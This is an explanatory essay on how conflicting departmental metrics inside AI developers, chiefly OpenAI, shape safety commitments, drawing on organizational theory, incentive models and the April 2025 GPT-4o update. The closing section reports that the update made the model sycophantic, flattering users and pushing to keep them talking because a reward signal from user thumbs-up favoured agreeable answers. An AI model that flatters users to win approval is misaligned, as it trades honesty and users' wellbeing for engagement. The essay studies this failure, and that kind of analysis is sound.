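# How internal divisions with conflicting metrics shape AI developers' safety commitments

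## The groups inside an AI developer and the safety promises it makes

AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train and release general-purpose AI models. They divide their work among groups, each with its own task, staff and measures of success. They also make safety commitments, which are promises about safety that outsiders can at least partly check. A company makes these promises as a whole, but particular groups have to carry them out, and doing so can make a group perform worse on its own measures.

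Herbert Simon, Richard Cyert and James March developed the behavioral theory of the firm in the mid-twentieth century. They started from the observation that a company has no single goal. Its groups have their own goals and reach workable, often temporary settlements with one another.

Most of the public evidence on how these groups work at AI developers is about OpenAI, partly because of lawsuits and departures and partly because the company has published accounts of its own mistakes. Other developers have comparable groups, though their names and boundaries differ and often change.

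### The groups and their measures

Product groups run the services that people use and pay for, and their main measure, how often people use them, is the best documented of any group's. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) traced this measure to early 2023, when OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that the step was controversial because OpenAI had previously judged its work by whether research demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the daily and weekly return rates of users had become an important measure. That October, Turley sent all employees a link to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure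 by saying that people return to a product they find useful. Revenue matters too, since the company needs billions from investors for chips and staff, but the article gives no revenue target for the product group.

Capability researchers train more able models. Benchmark scores, the results on standard sets of test questions, clearly help developers select models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe engineers building many versions of an update and keeping the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. It is an inference that the same scores decide a researcher's standing or pay. The weight of release dates is also an inference, although in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, the newsletter aidatumpoint quotes a July 2026 memo in which OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that release cycles "have come down greatly".

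Safety researchers study how models fail and how to prevent it. One group at OpenAI worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Research like this takes months to produce a single result, whereas the product group gets a new figure every day. No public source shows how OpenAI evaluates these researchers, so it is again an inference that they are measured by their findings. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president in July 2026 and that its head of safety left.

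Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules on how people may use a product, and handle abuse and harm to users. What they look for is better documented than how managers judge them. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests a few ways to test safeguards against misuse, including response-time targets for monitoring staff and the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse). OpenAI offers these as examples, so they may not be the targets its staff work to.

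Security groups protect the company's systems, above all its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists the outside audits and certifications that the company's security program has to pass. Security groups are presumably also judged on whether breaches occur.

Policy staff deal with governments and help decide what the company allows. Their metrics are the least visible of any group's. Legal deadlines are the closest thing to a visible metric, and at OpenAI, policy staff share responsibility for meeting them with lawyers and compliance officers.

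### From training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public account of how a developer updates a model. The company published it after withdrawing an update that caused GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to flatter users.

An update starts from a base model that has already learned to predict text. Staff first train it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Someone has to decide how much each signal counts, and that decision sets much of the balance between pleasing users and other aims before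 any reviewer sees the model. Staff also tend to test many small changes separately and then combine them into one candidate, which can behave in ways that none of the separate tests revealed.

OpenAI then reviews the candidate model. Offline evaluations test it on fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation, and OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for usefulness. Experts also talk to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations mainly test whether a malicious user could get direct help in causing harm, but they also test how the model answers questions about suicide or health. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one, and staff compare ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

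| Step | Who acts | Power to stop a release, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Engineers and researchers building the update | Weak candidates drop out |
| Expert hands-on testing | Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone | Advice only |
| Safety evaluations | Safety staff | Yes for misuse; tests of hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress |
| A/B test | Product staff | Informs the decision |
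| Final decision | Company leadership | Yes |

The middle column is partly inferred from the groups' tasks, because OpenAI's account refers to the company almost entirely as "we". The order of the steps is also not quite certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the hands-on check after the A/B test, when the favored version already had good figures.

OpenAI has a written procedure for the final decision on its most capable models. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. An incremental update normally goes through this procedure only if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. A change of personality would not usually qualify, and OpenAI does not say in either document who decides on an ordinary update. Major launches also get far more outside testing. According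 to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on GPT-4o before its original launch, some with access to early versions for months.

OpenAI has since widened the list of results that can stop a release. In May 2025 it promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. By September 2026 it had added an earlier check. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended and can block it before OpenAI's own staff start using it.

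### Four kinds of safety commitment

In a resource pledge, a company promises money, staff or computing power for safety work. The closest current example is an OpenAI requirement that took effect in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring samples every token, the small units of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power required, though outsiders have only OpenAI's word for that figure. This ongoing requirement covers one activity, so it is narrower than a promised share of the company's whole computing budget and probably harder to drop without anyone noticing.

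Release conditions make a launch depend on a test result or a safeguard, and most appear in written safety frameworks. In 2026, OpenAI applied one when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks because the model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached that level and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later. The condition imposed a real delay on research and product groups, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when the model had passed.

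Usage rules limit who may use a model and for what. At Astra's launch, OpenAI planned to open the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers and to give defenders wider access later. A company can also move a risk from one kind of commitment to another. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, including a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Much of the work on that risk then shifts from the staff who test models against the framework before release to those who investigate misuse afterward.

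Duties to disclose oblige a company to publish something or report it to an authority. Some of them are now backed by law. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to that document, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further on paper, providing for Risk Reports and outside review of them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research organization's analysis of an earlier version of the policy, explains that the reports must give the company's reasoning for going ahead with a model as well as its test results. Disclosure duties are the easiest of the four to check from outside, at least when the question is whether a document appeared on time. It is much harder to tell whether the document is complete, and both companies allow for redactions.

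### Evidence about what happens inside

Company statements are detailed and come from people with full access. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, for example, contains admissions that no outsider could have supplied. But a company chooses when to publish and what to leave out, and when it writes as "we", readers cannot tell which group wanted what. Frameworks are also limited as evidence, because they set out what staff should do without recording whether they did it.

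Leaked messages were written at the time of the decision, before anyone knew how it would turn out. Turley's October 2025 message reached reporters through four employees with access to the company's internal chat. But people who leak usually have a grievance or a cause, and the public tends to see a few striking lines without the replies.

Court documents can reveal material that a company would not have volunteered. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. But lawyers on each side pick the passages that help their client, and a complaint consists of allegations that no court has yet tested.

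Former staff can explain what a document meant and who opposed it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology in 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. She later told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." But people tend to remember the warnings that came true, and those who left over a dispute are a poor sample of everyone involved. Current employees have reason to avoid criticizing their employer. Some of the more than 40 current and former staff behind the Times investigation spoke with OpenAI's approval, while others stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs.

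Interview studies, in which academics ask staff at several companies similar questions, are the best protection against basing a theory on one notorious case. The staff who volunteer may be unusually worried or unusually proud, and each mainly knows their own group. Anonymity lets them talk, but it also makes it hard to match what they describe to a particular release.

These sources sometimes contradict one another on basic facts. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI flatly denied it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both versions. According to the article, nobody disputes that separate senior staff are now responsible for biological and for cyber risk, but there is disagreement over whether that still amounts to a team.

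Outsiders working on the premises are a newer source of evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that are due to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes discussions with employees and rules on conflicts of interest. These assessors can see far more than a reporter can, but they depend on the company for access.

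## Local rationality: how sensible decisions in each group add up to a poor one

Every group at an AI developer can do its job well while the company makes a poor decision. The behavioral theory of the firm explains this through local rationality, in which each group solves its part of a problem sensibly according to its own goal, with no guarantee that the parts fit together. The idea developed over three books published between 1947 and 1963.

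### Where the theory came from

Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) starts from the limits of human attention. Simon thought no real manager could know a company's options, foresee the result of each and pick the best, although economists usually treated a company as a single mind that did so. His reason was that people cannot handle a whole problem "as a set of simultaneous relations", a phrase that appears in *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations. A company therefore divides the problem, gives each piece to different people and relies on their superiors to settle any clashes.

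People also come to identify with the group they work in, a point Simon often returned to (Koumakhov, 2016, *Simon on Social Identification*). Members learn to expect the same things and interpret events the same way, which makes it easier for them to work together and makes their opinions more alike.

Simon, March and Cyert worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where the Ford Foundation was supporting a new business school. Economists there mixed freely with people interested in psychology and sociology, according to Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) came out of this work. It defines conflict as a "breakdown in the standard mechanisms of decision-making" that makes it hard for a person or group to choose what to do.

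March and Simon thought that conflict arises when groups must decide jointly but differ in their goals or in how they see the facts. They must decide jointly when their work is interdependent or when they share resources. Both are true at an AI developer. Product and safety staff cannot each release their own version of a model to the same users, and training runs and safety tests compete for the same chips.

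Disagreement about facts can be enough to cause conflict between groups. *Content and process* describes a dispute at Motorola, where the head office and a new division saw a new technology as an opportunity while an older division saw it as a threat. The company eventually separated the two divisions so that each could concentrate on its own technology. An AI developer would find it harder to separate its product and safety groups, since both work on the same model.

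In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They saw a company as a coalition of the groups and people whose agreement it needs in order to act. Its goals come from continual bargaining within that coalition, so they need not be consistent.

Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, contrasts Simon, who focused mainly on people's limited ability to process information, with March, who focused mainly on their conflicting interests. An AI developer can have both problems, but they need different remedies. Better information helps staff who have overlooked something but does much less for groups that want different things.

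### Acting while goals stay in conflict

Cyert and March used the term "quasi-resolution of conflict" for arrangements that let a company act without reconciling its conflicting goals. They described three: local rationality, acceptable-level rules and sequential attention.

Local rationality gives each group only a few goals to think about, ideally just one. This works well when the work divides cleanly. *The Uneasy Organizational Matching* explains that people can solve separable problems locally and in parallel, but that some problems do not separate. A team that fixes a chatbot's billing page can mostly ignore the team that guards the model weights. But the chatbot's tone affects return rates, the quality of answers and users' well-being. If a different group manages each of these, there may be nobody managing how they interact.

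Under an acceptable-level rule, a goal need only reach a set level, after which the decision depends on other goals. Pitelis (2007), in *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, explains that companies set targets and try to meet them because their limited information and ability to calculate prevent them from working out the best possible result. A safety test with a pass mark is such a rule. A model that barely passes is treated the same as one that passes easily, so any safety improvement beyond the pass mark does not affect the decision.

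Sequential attention means dealing with conflicting goals one after another. A company might pursue growth for one quarter and repair its reputation in the next, without ever deciding how much of one it would give up for the other. *Content and process* quotes the organizational researcher Henrich Greve, who describes goals handled this way as "constraints to be satisfied in some order of priority". He thought this saves mental effort and reduces political conflict but can lead to worse decisions.

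Organizational slack, the resources a company has beyond what it needs to meet its current targets and keep its members, makes all of this easier. With enough money and chips, a developer can pay for both a product launch and a slow safety study without anyone having to say which matters more. Slack accumulates when a company does well and serves as a reserve when it does badly, though Cyert and March did not think that managers build it up deliberately. As it runs out, groups have to compete for what is left, and conflicts that spare resources had hidden become visible.

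Cyert and March wrote that these arrangements "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension". A small invented example shows how this can cause problems.

### Three versions of an update

Suppose a developer must release one of three versions of a chatbot update. The product team measures the change in the percentage of users who return. Some chats contain unwanted answers, such as flattery, but the safety team's listed tests don't cover them.

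| Version | Returning users | Chats with unwanted answers | Safety's listed tests | Research's benchmarks | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 points | 18% | Pass | Tied | −6 |
| B | +1 point | 6% | Pass | Tied | −2 |
| C | 0 points | 4% | Pass | Tied | −4 |

Research staff have no reason to prefer any version, and safety staff have no failed test to cite. The company therefore decides by the product group's measure, on which A clearly scores best, and releases A. Every group has done what its managers asked.

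The last column assumes that the value of a version is four times the gain in returning users minus the percentage of chats with unwanted answers. For A this is 4 × 3 − 18 = −6, for B it is 4 × 1 − 6 = −2, and for C it is 4 × 0 − 4 = −4. B was therefore the best choice and A the worst. (The negative scores only rank the three versions. They do not mean that the company should keep its current model, which presumably gives some unwanted answers too.)

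The weight of four is arbitrary, but B is the best version at any weight between two and six. Below two, C is best, and above six, the company values returning users enough to make A the best choice.

If managers judged all three groups by the formula in the last column, every group would prefer B. That would require the company to measure unwanted answers before release and agree on the weight, a question its usual arrangements let it avoid.

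A new safety test would need less agreement. If safety staff rejected any version with unwanted answers in more than 10% of chats, A would fail, and B would then beat C on product's own measure. The limit has to be in the right range, because 20% would let A through and 5% would leave only C.

Giving safety staff a veto would change nothing by itself, because A passes every test they run. If they also learned the percentages in the table, they would presumably veto A. But if their managers judged them only on how rare unwanted answers were, they would have reason to veto B too, and the company would end up with C, which is better than A but not the best. A veto moves the decision to another group, which may also have a narrow goal.

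The numbers in the example are invented, but the missing test is realistic. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to block launches over personality problems. That promise corresponds to the example's new test.

### Do managers see only their own department's problems?

Product staff could notice the flattery by reading some chats, but a small experiment that DeWitt Dearborn and Simon published in 1958 suggests why they might not. *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a book chapter on selective perception, gives the main figures. Twenty-three middle managers read a detailed case about a steel company and named the problem that a new president should deal with first. Six of them worked in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight in other jobs. Five of the six sales managers (83%) named sales, but only five of the other 17 (29%) did.

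If department made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of at least five of the six sales managers choosing sales. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this was one case with a very small group. The managers were asked to think about the whole company, so their own department's targets should not have mattered, yet most of the sales managers chose sales.

Later studies make the finding look less general. In *Selectivity and selective perception*, Walsh examined managers' entire work histories and the structure of their beliefs, then gave them a loosely defined problem. The managers were not "simple-minded information processors". In *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, a field study of top executives, Waller, Huber and Glick (1995) found that the departments executives had worked in did not affect which changes they noticed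 in their companies' surroundings.

In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) repeated Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and concluded that the two studies reached different answers because they used different procedures. Managers took a broader view when the experimenters encouraged them to name more problems. Beyer and colleagues also found that most of the links between experience and perception were negative. This may mean that experience narrows people's view more by making them overlook some problems than by making them notice others.

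What people report seems to depend a good deal on what they are asked. The evidence does not support the idea that a career in one department makes them unable to see anything outside it. A developer may therefore be wrong to ask each group for its single biggest concern before a release, because asking for a full list would probably bring out more.

Local rationality does not depend on the original experiment. Product staff may be fully aware of the flattery and still favor A because their managers reward them for returning users, a problem economists study as multitask incentives. Or they may have noticed a few flattering answers but have no way to know that the rate is 18%.

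### A simulation in which each rule works alone

It is difficult to show in a real company that every group acted sensibly and that their combined decisions caused the failure. Morecroft (1983), in *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems*, showed this in a simulation instead. He based the simulation on his larger model of an office equipment company, a model he had built mostly from interviews and discussions with people who knew the business.

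Under the simulation's two main decision rules, managers set a sales target 5% above a running average of past sales, and salespeople work more overtime when they fall short of it. Morecroft raised the work needed for each sale from 60 hours to 90 and tested the rules separately.

Raising overtime and lowering the target are both reasonable reactions to a fall in sales. When the target was held fixed, overtime rose from 10% to almost 40% of normal hours, mostly within two months. Managers gradually lowered the target when overtime was held fixed instead, and within a year the drop in the target equaled more than 60% of the fall in sales.

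Morecroft then simulated the rules together and let long hours and missed targets reduce motivation. At first, the extra overtime hid how much harder selling had become, so managers lowered the target too slowly. Salespeople kept working long hours and became discouraged. Six months after the change, they were achieving less than a well-motivated sales force would have without overtime. Sales fell further, but managers could not tell how much of this was due to the market and how much to low morale. They kept up the pressure, which made things worse. The company spent more than two years selling well below its potential.

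This result depends on Morecroft's assumptions about motivation and on a large shock. When he made each sale take only 20% longer, the two rules worked well together, so the simulation does not show that divided companies usually fail. Its value is in the method, which Morecroft called partial model testing. If each rule gives good results while everything else stays constant, but the full system gives bad ones, the problem is in how the rules interact.

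AI developers run the same risk when they combine separately tested changes into one update. Morecroft also found that the trap became much less likely if managers knew about motivation and acted on it, without the salespeople having to work any harder.

### Bad faith, shirking, groupthink and error

A bad release can have other causes, and the example of the three versions helps to separate them.

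Bad faith would mean that product staff knew about the 18% rate and hid it. The economist Oliver Williamson called this opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile". In pure local rationality, nobody hides anything, and staff would share the figure if asked. The line between the two is not always clear, because Cyert and March expected groups to slant the information they pass on. A product manager who reports the gain in users first and mentions the complaints on the last page has not exactly lied. Bad faith can also occur at the company level, if leaders publish a safety policy they never intend to follow. Decoupling, in which daily work goes on without following the formal policy, can look the same from outside.

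Safety staff in the example run every listed test properly, so they are not shirking, as they would be if they skipped half of the tests and reported that A had passed. More effort would not help them catch the flattery, because their tests do not cover it. If product staff worked harder, they might produce a version with even more returning users and even more flattery. Similarly, the salespeople in Morecroft's simulation worked longer hours and sold less.

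Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. It requires people who talk to one another and want to agree, whereas the company in the example would release A even if its groups were on bad terms or hardly spoke. A developer can have both problems. The group loyalty that interested Simon could produce groupthink within the product team, while local rationality explains why the product team and the safety team do not correct each other. A devil's advocate in product meetings might help with groupthink, but would still lack the figure for unwanted answers if nobody had collected it.

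A plain error is a mistake by the standards of a person's own job. For example, an analyst might misread the A/B test and report a three-point gain for a version that gained nothing. A careful colleague in the same group could catch that mistake. In a case of local rationality, the colleague would check the analysis, find it correct and approve it.

A bad decision can have several of these causes, so it helps to ask what would have prevented it. Local rationality is a good explanation if sharing a figure or adding a test would have been enough. If staff concealed the figure, or had a test and did not run it, something else explains the decision.

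### Why the chief executive cannot simply set the weights

It seems the chief executive could easily resolve the conflict between metrics by telling every group to count one point of returning users as worth four points of unwanted answers.

Simon expected superiors to settle conflicts between groups, and *Content and process* gives reasons why they might do it well. Senior executives depend less on the success of any one product or measure than their subordinates do, so they are more willing to abandon a failure. They also have the authority to move resources between groups. In the example, a chief executive who had all the figures and applied the formula would choose B.

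But the chief executive has to get those figures from groups with an interest in the result. Suppose product staff decide not to count mild flattery, which happens to be common only in A, and so report unwanted answers in 13% of A's chats instead of 18%. With the official weight of four, A scores −1 and beats B, so the company still releases A even though everyone has obeyed the order. Cyert and March pointed out that people who receive slanted information learn to allow for it. A chief executive may therefore adjust product's figures, but it is hard to know by how much.

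Most decisions also never reach the chief executive. Staff balance the reward signals during training, before there is anything to release, and a single weight set by the chief executive is not enough for them to decide how to handle each signal.

Chief executives are also limited in what they can order. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management, observed in 1938 that in good organizations "orders will not be issued that cannot or will not be obeyed". March described the executive as a "political broker" who cannot end conflict just by paying people and getting them to agree on an overall goal. He and Cyert had the impression that most managers spend more time managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world.

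Part of that work is making side payments, which are things given to a group in return for its cooperation. They can be money or authority, but Cyert and March thought many were promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor their fields. A chief executive might similarly keep safety researchers by promising them computing power, or reassure product staff by promising a launch date. Each promise makes it harder to change the company's priorities later. The weights a chief executive announces for the company's goals may already be the result of such bargains.

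There is less evidence for this political view than its influence might suggest, and *Content and process* describes empirical research on coalitions as sparse. It covers a study by Desai (2016), which argues that boards become more involved when a company performs badly, forcing managers to compromise. If so, a chief executive's freedom to set priorities depends partly on how well the company is doing. Gibbons admits that economists have barely begun to capture Cyert and March's view of management in formal models.

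A determined chief executive can force through or stop a single release. If the chief executive knew about the 18% rate and chose A anyway, having judged the growth worth it, then the release reflects the leader's priorities and local rationality explains little. Telling these two explanations apart in a real case requires knowing which figures had reached the person who made the decision.

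## When one goal is measured and the other is not

In the example of the three chatbot versions, version A won because the company counted returning users but not unwanted answers. Nobody had decided that growth mattered more than avoiding flattery.

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the general problem in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of his examples, universities hope that professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research. Professors have limited time, so those who want a promotion spend less of it on teaching. Kerr thought they were responding sensibly to the rewards. He partly blamed managers' fondness for simple, objective figures. A dean can easily count a professor's articles but has no comparable measure of what the students learned.

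Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a wise way to do it. This is close to Cyert and March's idea that a company can act without reconciling its goals. But rewarding only one goal works only if people keep doing the unrewarded work.

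### The best bonus when part of the job goes unmeasured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned the problem into a mathematical model. One of their examples is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which standardized tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with test scores. If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus is:

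b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

b is the bonus per unit of measured performance. B₁ is the benefit to the school of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it. The cross-cost, C₁₂, is how much more tiring one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other. The risk term, rσ², is the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay (r) times the amount of luck in the test scores (σ²). The formula follows from a general rule for any number of tasks if the error in measuring the second task is infinite.

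Suppose that both benefits, both own-cost terms and the risk term equal 1. The best bonus then depends only on the cross-cost.

| Cross-cost | Calculation | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (each task makes the other easier) | 1.5 / 1.75 | 0.86 |
| 0 (the tasks do not compete) | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (the tasks compete) | 0.5 / 1.75 | 0.29 |
| 1 (effort on one fully displaces the other) | 0 / 1 | 0 |

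When the tasks do not compete, the best bonus is 0.50 rather than 1 only because a bonus makes the teacher's pay uncertain. At a cross-cost of 0.5, each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes half a unit away from higher-order thinking, so the school's net gain, the numerator, falls from 1 to 0.5. The denominator also falls, from 2 to 1.75, because a teacher who can take effort from the other task responds more strongly to a bonus, and the school can get the same extra effort with less of the teacher's pay at risk. This only partly offsets the lost teaching, and the best bonus drops to about 0.29.

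A more reliable test of basic skills would not remove the problem. Even if luck did not affect the scores, the best bonus would be 0.5 at a cross-cost of 0.5, compared with 1 if the tasks did not compete. An AI developer that measures its return rate precisely, or a social media company such as Facebook that sets engagement targets, still needs to know what its staff neglected in order to raise the number.

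Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a home-remodeling contractor whose work is worthless without some attention to qualities the homeowner cannot measure, such as care over details. A bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's attention to speed. With a fixed wage, the contractor would willingly divide the time as the homeowner asked, because the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, whereas earlier models usually assumed that nobody works without a bonus. The newer assumption seems reasonable for safety researchers, many of whom presumably care about the subject, but the model implies that their safety work is at risk if they can earn rewards for something else.

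Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore recommended dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. Consistent with their theory, owners of McDonald's and Burger King franchises kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A strong bonus might have led those managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they did not own.

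AI developers divide the work in roughly this way between product staff and safety researchers, which protects the researchers' time. But both groups' work informs a single release decision, in which somebody has to weigh a product metric against a judgment about safety, and the model does not cover that decision. The model is also about pay, and while Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe return rates as an important measure at OpenAI, they do not report that anyone's pay depended on them.

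### What product managers are rewarded for

Product managers decide what goes into a product and get it ready for release, so it matters what they are rewarded for. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers about the responsible use of generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs. Most of the interviewees worked in technology, but the survey covered many industries, including manufacturing and retail. Few of the respondents are likely to work at an AI developer. Google funded the research.

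One interviewee, whom the researchers call Jae, wanted a promotion but said that getting one required releasing a product, because promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". Other interviewees also described conflicts between their incentives and their companies' principles. Another interviewee, called Jack, complained that employees' targets were all about growth and speed.

In the survey, 37% of respondents said a lack of incentives made it harder to use generative AI responsibly, and 77% said it was unclear what responsibility looked like. These problems are connected, since a company can hardly measure or reward something it has not defined. Jae said many people did not know what to test or why they needed to test.

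The least demanding practices were generally the most common. About 47% of respondents had taken steps to protect private data, but 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Clear incentives were associated with the more demanding practices, such as audits and bias tests, but had no statistically significant link with protecting data.

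Written policies had a stronger association with adversarial testing. The odds that respondents had done such testing were about 14 times higher if their employer had a policy on generative AI. This figure is probably imprecise, because only about 43 people in the survey had done any. Policies also may not be the cause, since a company that takes testing seriously may be more likely to write one.

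Some managers assumed that another team had dealt with the risks. One said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved the tool he was using. Smith and colleagues concluded that product managers see themselves as following standards set by their superiors, even though engineers and ethics staff in earlier studies saw product managers as the people who decide.

### Why adding more goals can stop progress

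*Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) uses a simulation to show how an obvious remedy, giving every group both goals and a measure for each, can go wrong.

Each simulated company made 24 yes-or-no decisions, divided among four departments, and pursued between one and eight goals. Every decision affected every goal by an amount drawn at random. In each of 250 rounds, a department tried reversing one decision and kept the change only if it helped at least one goal and harmed none. Ethiraj and Levinthal chose this rule because research suggests that people struggle to trade a loss on one goal against a gain on another. They ran each version of the simulation 250 times and averaged the results.

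Performance started at about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to about 0.66 with one goal and to 0.58 with two, but did not improve with eight.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If decisions do not affect one another, a change has a one-in-two chance of helping any particular goal, a one-in-four chance of helping two goals at once, and a one-in-256 chance of helping eight. A company with 24 decisions and eight goals will usually have no change available that helps all eight. When Ethiraj and Levinthal made the decisions affect one another, companies with up to four goals did slightly better, but those with eight still made no progress.

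Companies improved again when each department had only one or two of the goals, or when everyone pursued one goal and ignored the rest. So there is a good reason for the narrow goals that produce local rationality. A developer that rejected every update scoring worse on any measure might never release an update.

But the simulation probably makes narrow goals look safer than they are. Its goals are almost independent, so pursuing one does not harm the others on average. A chatbot's return rate and its tendency to flatter are unlikely to be independent, since people often enjoy flattery. The result also depends on how managers work together. The Strategic Management Society's *Moving from purpose to objectives to performance* describes a later simulation that compared managers with separate objectives to managers who all shared the full set. The paper reports a "common purpose advantage",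 which suggests that sharing goals can sometimes work better than dividing them.

Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, tested how having multiple goals affects performance, using data on the goals and results of French manufacturers. Companies did better on a measure when it was an explicit goal, but worse as the number of other goals increased. According to *Content and process*, the extra goals hurt performance on market share, costs and exports, but not on revenue or profit margins, which may depend less on a company's other goals.

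Obloj and Sengul also found a benefit in pursuing two goals together, because a company's results on them then moved together more closely. Sengul suggests in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* that having both goals helps companies find changes that serve both, such as a new process that improves quality without reducing efficiency. The drawbacks of extra goals were smaller at companies with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay, and larger at those that relied on information technology for coordination.

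These companies chose their own goals, so some may have set a cost target because they already knew how to cut costs. The study also compares only measured goals, so it cannot show what happens to unmeasured ones. It does suggest that a developer could reduce flattery by making that an explicit goal, and that it might then do somewhat worse on its other goals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

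OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own good, but the company's release process did not test for it. In April 2025, this led to the best-documented case of an AI developer putting a measured goal ahead of an unmeasured one.

The problem began in training, where the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal made such answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

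This resembles Kerr's problem, although a model, unlike a professor, does not choose how to spend limited working hours. Lambert (2025) argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI had added complexity to its training faster than it had extended its tests.

A version that became known inside the company as HH performed best in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

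The Model Behavior team, which did the hands-on testing, thought HH felt off. It tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team created an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

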